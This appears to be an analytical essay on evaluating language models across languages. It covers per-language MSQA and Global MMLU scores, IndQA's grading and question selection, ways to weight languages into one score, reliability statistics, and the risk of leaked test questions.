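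An average of 94.0% across the 42 languages of Global MMLU can hide a low score in one of them. Fable 5.1 could have scored 95% in 41 languages and only 53% in the last. The real spread is probably much smaller, but speakers of Yoruba or Igbo, two of the languages covered, can't check this from the average. Results by language would be especially informative because Global MMLU asks the same questions in every language.

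Anthropic's choice of tests has also narrowed. In June, Anthropic reported results for Claude Fable 5 on INCLUDE, the collection of local exams in 44 languages, and in July Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 5. Without INCLUDE, the September card's multilingual results contain no test written about places outside India. (Fable 5.1 is no longer the company's newest model, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented its successor in November.)

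Scores on translated MMLU are also close to the maximum. The four Claude models in the September card score between 89.0% and 94.0%, and some of the remaining errors may come from faulty questions or translations. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) described MMMLU, another translation of MMLU, as saturated.

### IndQA and SEA-HELM

OpenAI built IndQA to test knowledge of Indian culture and everyday life. It has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English common in conversation. The 261 Indian experts who wrote and reviewed the questions include a Telugu screenwriter, a Kannada dictionary editor and a chess grandmaster.

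The answers are free text, and each question has its own list of criteria, each worth a set number of points. A model checks which criteria an answer meets. If the criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and an answer meets all but the 3-point one, it scores 7 out of 10. This scoring gives credit for partial knowledge, which exact matching does not, but it requires a grader that works well in all 12 languages. OpenAI doesn't say how often its grader agrees with the experts.

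OpenAI does report scores by language and subject. It warns against using them to compare languages, because each language has different questions, and plans instead to track progress within a family of models. But the way it selected the questions makes progress hard to measure too. It kept only questions that most of its strongest models at the time had failed: GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for part of the set, GPT-5. OpenAI acknowledges that this may put its models at a disadvantage against competitors. It also makes the older models a misleadingly low baseline, because an equally capable successor that tended to get different questions wrong would outscore them. Comparisons between models that weren't used to select the questions are safer.

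Regional suites can test several abilities separately. Chen and colleagues describe SEA-HELM, a suite for Southeast Asian languages, as covering language skill, culture, safety and general ability. With only a single score for Thai, a developer couldn't tell whether a model was weak in the language or lacked facts about Thailand. Good results on the language tests and bad results on the cultural ones would suggest looking for missing facts.

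### When the average and the minimum disagree

MSQA, the set of short-answer questions from local sources, reports scores for each language. Claude Opus 4.7 has a higher overall F-score than GPT-5.2 (49.0 against 45.4), but its lowest score in any language is 11.3, in Chinese, while GPT-5.2's lowest is 30.1, in Japanese. By these scores, Opus 4.7 is the better choice for Korean (62.8 against 46.6) and GPT-5.2 is the better choice for Thai (45.1 against 16.9).

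The very low score in Chinese probably reflects caution, since Opus 4.7 declined 38.8% of all questions, compared with 4.1% for GPT-5.2. The formula for the F-score allows a rough estimate of how often it declined in Chinese. Across all languages, Opus 4.7 was right on 64.5% of the questions it attempted. If it was equally accurate in Chinese and declined a share N of the questions, then

$$0.113 = \frac{2 \times 0.645\,(1-N)}{2-N}$$

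which gives an N of about 0.90. Even if it was right on only 30% of the Chinese questions it attempted, it must have declined about 77% of them. The score of 11.3 therefore says little about how much Opus 4.7 knows about China, although a Chinese user who keeps getting no answer is still poorly served.

How to score a non-answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Opus 4.7 ranks 14th of the 21 models by share of correct answers and 7th by F-score. If each wrong answer cancels out a right one, it ranks 2nd with 17.8 points (39.5% correct minus 21.7% wrong), behind Gemini 3.1 Pro with 38.3, while GPT-5.2 gets −6.9. Anthropic reports a "net accuracy score", presumably calculated this way, for factual questions but not in its multilingual results. If developers published the shares of correct, wrong and missing answers in each language, readers could choose their own penalty for errors.

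### Ways to combine languages into one score

The table combines the single-language MSQA scores in several ways. For the native-speaker weights, I count about 1 billion speakers of Chinese, 480 million of Spanish, 390 million of English and between 30 and 240 million of each of the other languages.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | Doubao 2.0 Pro (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question counts equally (published score) | 49.0 | 45.4 | 44.3 |
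| Every language counts equally | 47.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| Weighted by native speakers | 39.5 | 43.4 | 50.6 |
| Weighted by all speakers | 45.3 | 45.8 | 50.7 |
| Average of the three lowest languages | 19.7 | 33.1 | 30.6 |
| Lowest language | 11.3 | 30.1 | 27.6 |

Each of the three models comes first under at least one method. Counting every question equally gives the most weight to the languages with the most questions. In MSQA these are English and Chinese, which make up 28% of the total.

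Weighting languages equally favours speakers of small languages and models with broad coverage. The result then depends on which languages the test includes. In a test that includes Danish, Norwegian, Swedish and Chinese, the three Scandinavian languages together get three times the weight of Chinese, although they have just over 20 million speakers and Chinese has more than a billion.

Weighting by speakers favours large languages and the models trained most heavily on them. Chinese makes up about 37% of the native-speaker score, which is why Doubao scores so well. Small languages hardly affect the result. If GPT-5.2 lost all its ability to answer in Thai, its score would fall by only about 1 point. Counting second-language speakers as well raises English to about 1.5 billion speakers and nearly closes the gap between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2.

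Judging a model by its lowest language score gives priority to the people it serves worst, and gives its developer a reason to improve their language. But on a locally written test, the lowest score may only show which questions are hardest. Japanese is the lowest-scoring language for 18 of the 21 models, and its questions are harder than most. Comparing each score with the best model's score in the same language partly corrects for this. GPT-5.2 trails Gemini 3.1 Pro by 22.7 points in Japanese but by 31.1 in Malay, so Malay is more likely to be its weaker language.

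The lowest of many noisy scores also tends to underestimate the true accuracy. If a model's true accuracy were 50% in all 11 languages and each language had 90 questions, its lowest score would be about 42% on average, by chance alone. With 42 languages, it would be below 39%. Averaging the three lowest scores reduces this problem.

Publishing no combined score helps readers who care about one language, but it also makes it easier for a developer to advertise only its best languages. The fairest option is probably to publish the full table of scores, with the number of questions per language, and to state the weights used in any summary score.

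### When to write a new local test

A pilot of about 200 questions, run on a few dozen models, can show whether a larger local test is worth paying for. The team should begin by estimating the pilot's reliability. One way is to split the questions at random into two halves and correlate the models' scores on them. Because each half is shorter than the whole pilot, this correlation r understates the reliability of the full set. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for the difference:

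$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

If the two halves of the pilot correlate at 0.6, the reliability of the whole pilot is 0.75. By the same theory, a test three times as long, with 600 similar questions, would have a reliability of 0.9.

The next step is to see how well existing scores predict the pilot scores. Thellmann and colleagues asked whether translated MMLU improves a prediction based on model size and reading skill. For a team considering a new test, the more useful figure is how much of the variance remains unexplained after including all of these. Some of that remainder is noise, so the stable part is

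$$(1 - R^2) - (1 - \text{reliability}) = \text{reliability} - R^2$$

If a test has a reliability of 0.75 and existing scores explain 70% of its variance, 30% is unexplained, but 25% is noise and only 5% reflects stable differences between models. A longer test would then mostly give a more precise measure of differences that existing scores already capture. In the Nordic and Baltic study, size, reading skill and translated MMLU together explain 96% of the variance on the Danish citizenship and residence tests, which leaves at most 4% for anything distinctive. They explain only 39% on SwedishFacts, which leaves up to 61%.

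With so few models, R-squared makes the prediction look better than it is, so the team should also predict scores for models left out of the regression, ideally whole families at a time, because related models resemble one another. In the Danish comparison, the contribution of translated MMLU was no longer significant when Thellmann and colleagues excluded the Cohere, Llama or Qwen models. A large, stable unexplained remainder could also come from answer format, as it may for SwedishFacts. Adding some questions without local content to the pilot, in the same format, would help separate the effect of format from that of local content.

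If little stable variance remains, existing tests can rank the models, but they don't show how often the best model is right about, say, Kenyan land law. A few hundred local questions are enough to estimate that, since 250 give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

Local speakers should check the content whatever the regression shows. Thellmann and colleagues had three professional native speakers judge whether each of 100 questions per language required local knowledge. The share of questions on which all three agreed ranged from 65% in Norwegian to 91% in Estonian. When GPT-5.2 disagreed with the majority, it usually labelled a neutral question culturally sensitive (35 cases, versus 12 of the reverse). A model can therefore do a first round of labelling, but its labels may exaggerate how local a test is.

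Standard agreement statistics can be misleading in such a check. The Danish annotators agreed unanimously on 84% of the questions, yet their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.25. They had labelled 92% of everything as sensitive, so two annotators would agree about 86% of the time by chance, and their actual rate was 89%. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

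$$\kappa = \frac{0.89 - 0.86}{1 - 0.86} \approx 0.25$$

(The unrounded rates give 0.25, slightly more than the rounded ones.) Kappa is low here more because the Danish questions are so uniform than because the annotators were confused.

Labelling a question as local knowledge also doesn't show whether it is worth asking. Reviewers should check that the stored answer is correct, that the wording sounds natural and that local people would care about the answer.

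### Cost and the case for translation

IndQA needed 261 experts for 2,278 questions, or about one for every nine questions. Few groups working on a small language could afford that many, which is the best argument for translated tests. Thellmann and colleagues found that translated tests work best where the subjects match. A Swedish hospital could therefore use translated questions on anatomy and pay local doctors to write only the questions on Swedish prescribing rules.

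The evidence for this approach comes from one translation system, DeepL, and five northern European languages. It may not extend to Swahili, where Dhar and colleagues found that most questions had shifted in difficulty. Thellmann and colleagues also stress that a good prediction doesn't make two tests interchangeable for every decision.

### Small samples

Benchmarks made on a low budget usually have few questions. MSQA has 1,064 questions across 11 languages and five cultural subjects, an average of 19 for each combination of language and subject. A score of 50% on 19 questions has a margin of error of about 22 points either way, so ranking models on Thai social norms, for example, would be almost meaningless. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

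MSQA runs each model five times. This reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but it doesn't make up for a limited set of questions, because every run covers the same 1,064 facts. A team with money for more testing should usually spend it on new questions rather than more runs.

### Leaked questions

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in training data, and models may then score well from memory. Some test makers therefore keep questions private. Anthropic's September card includes results from a private set of AutomationBench, an office-work test made by the software company Zapier, and from semi-private sets of the ARC Prize Foundation's reasoning puzzles.

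A local test could do the same by randomly splitting its questions into a public half and a private half. Suppose each half has 500 questions and a model scores 80% on the public half and 60% on the private one. Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 6 points, so the model has probably seen many of the public questions.

Keeping questions secret prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. The researchers who audited the Icelandic benchmarks, for example, could find faulty questions only because they had access to the data. Independent local reviewers could check the private half under a confidentiality agreement, and the test makers could publish it once they have written a replacement.

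Translating a test does little to protect against leaked answers. The English MMLU has been public for years, and a model that has memorised its answers may reproduce them when given the same questions in Estonian. A newly written local test is not in existing models' training data, though it could leak later.
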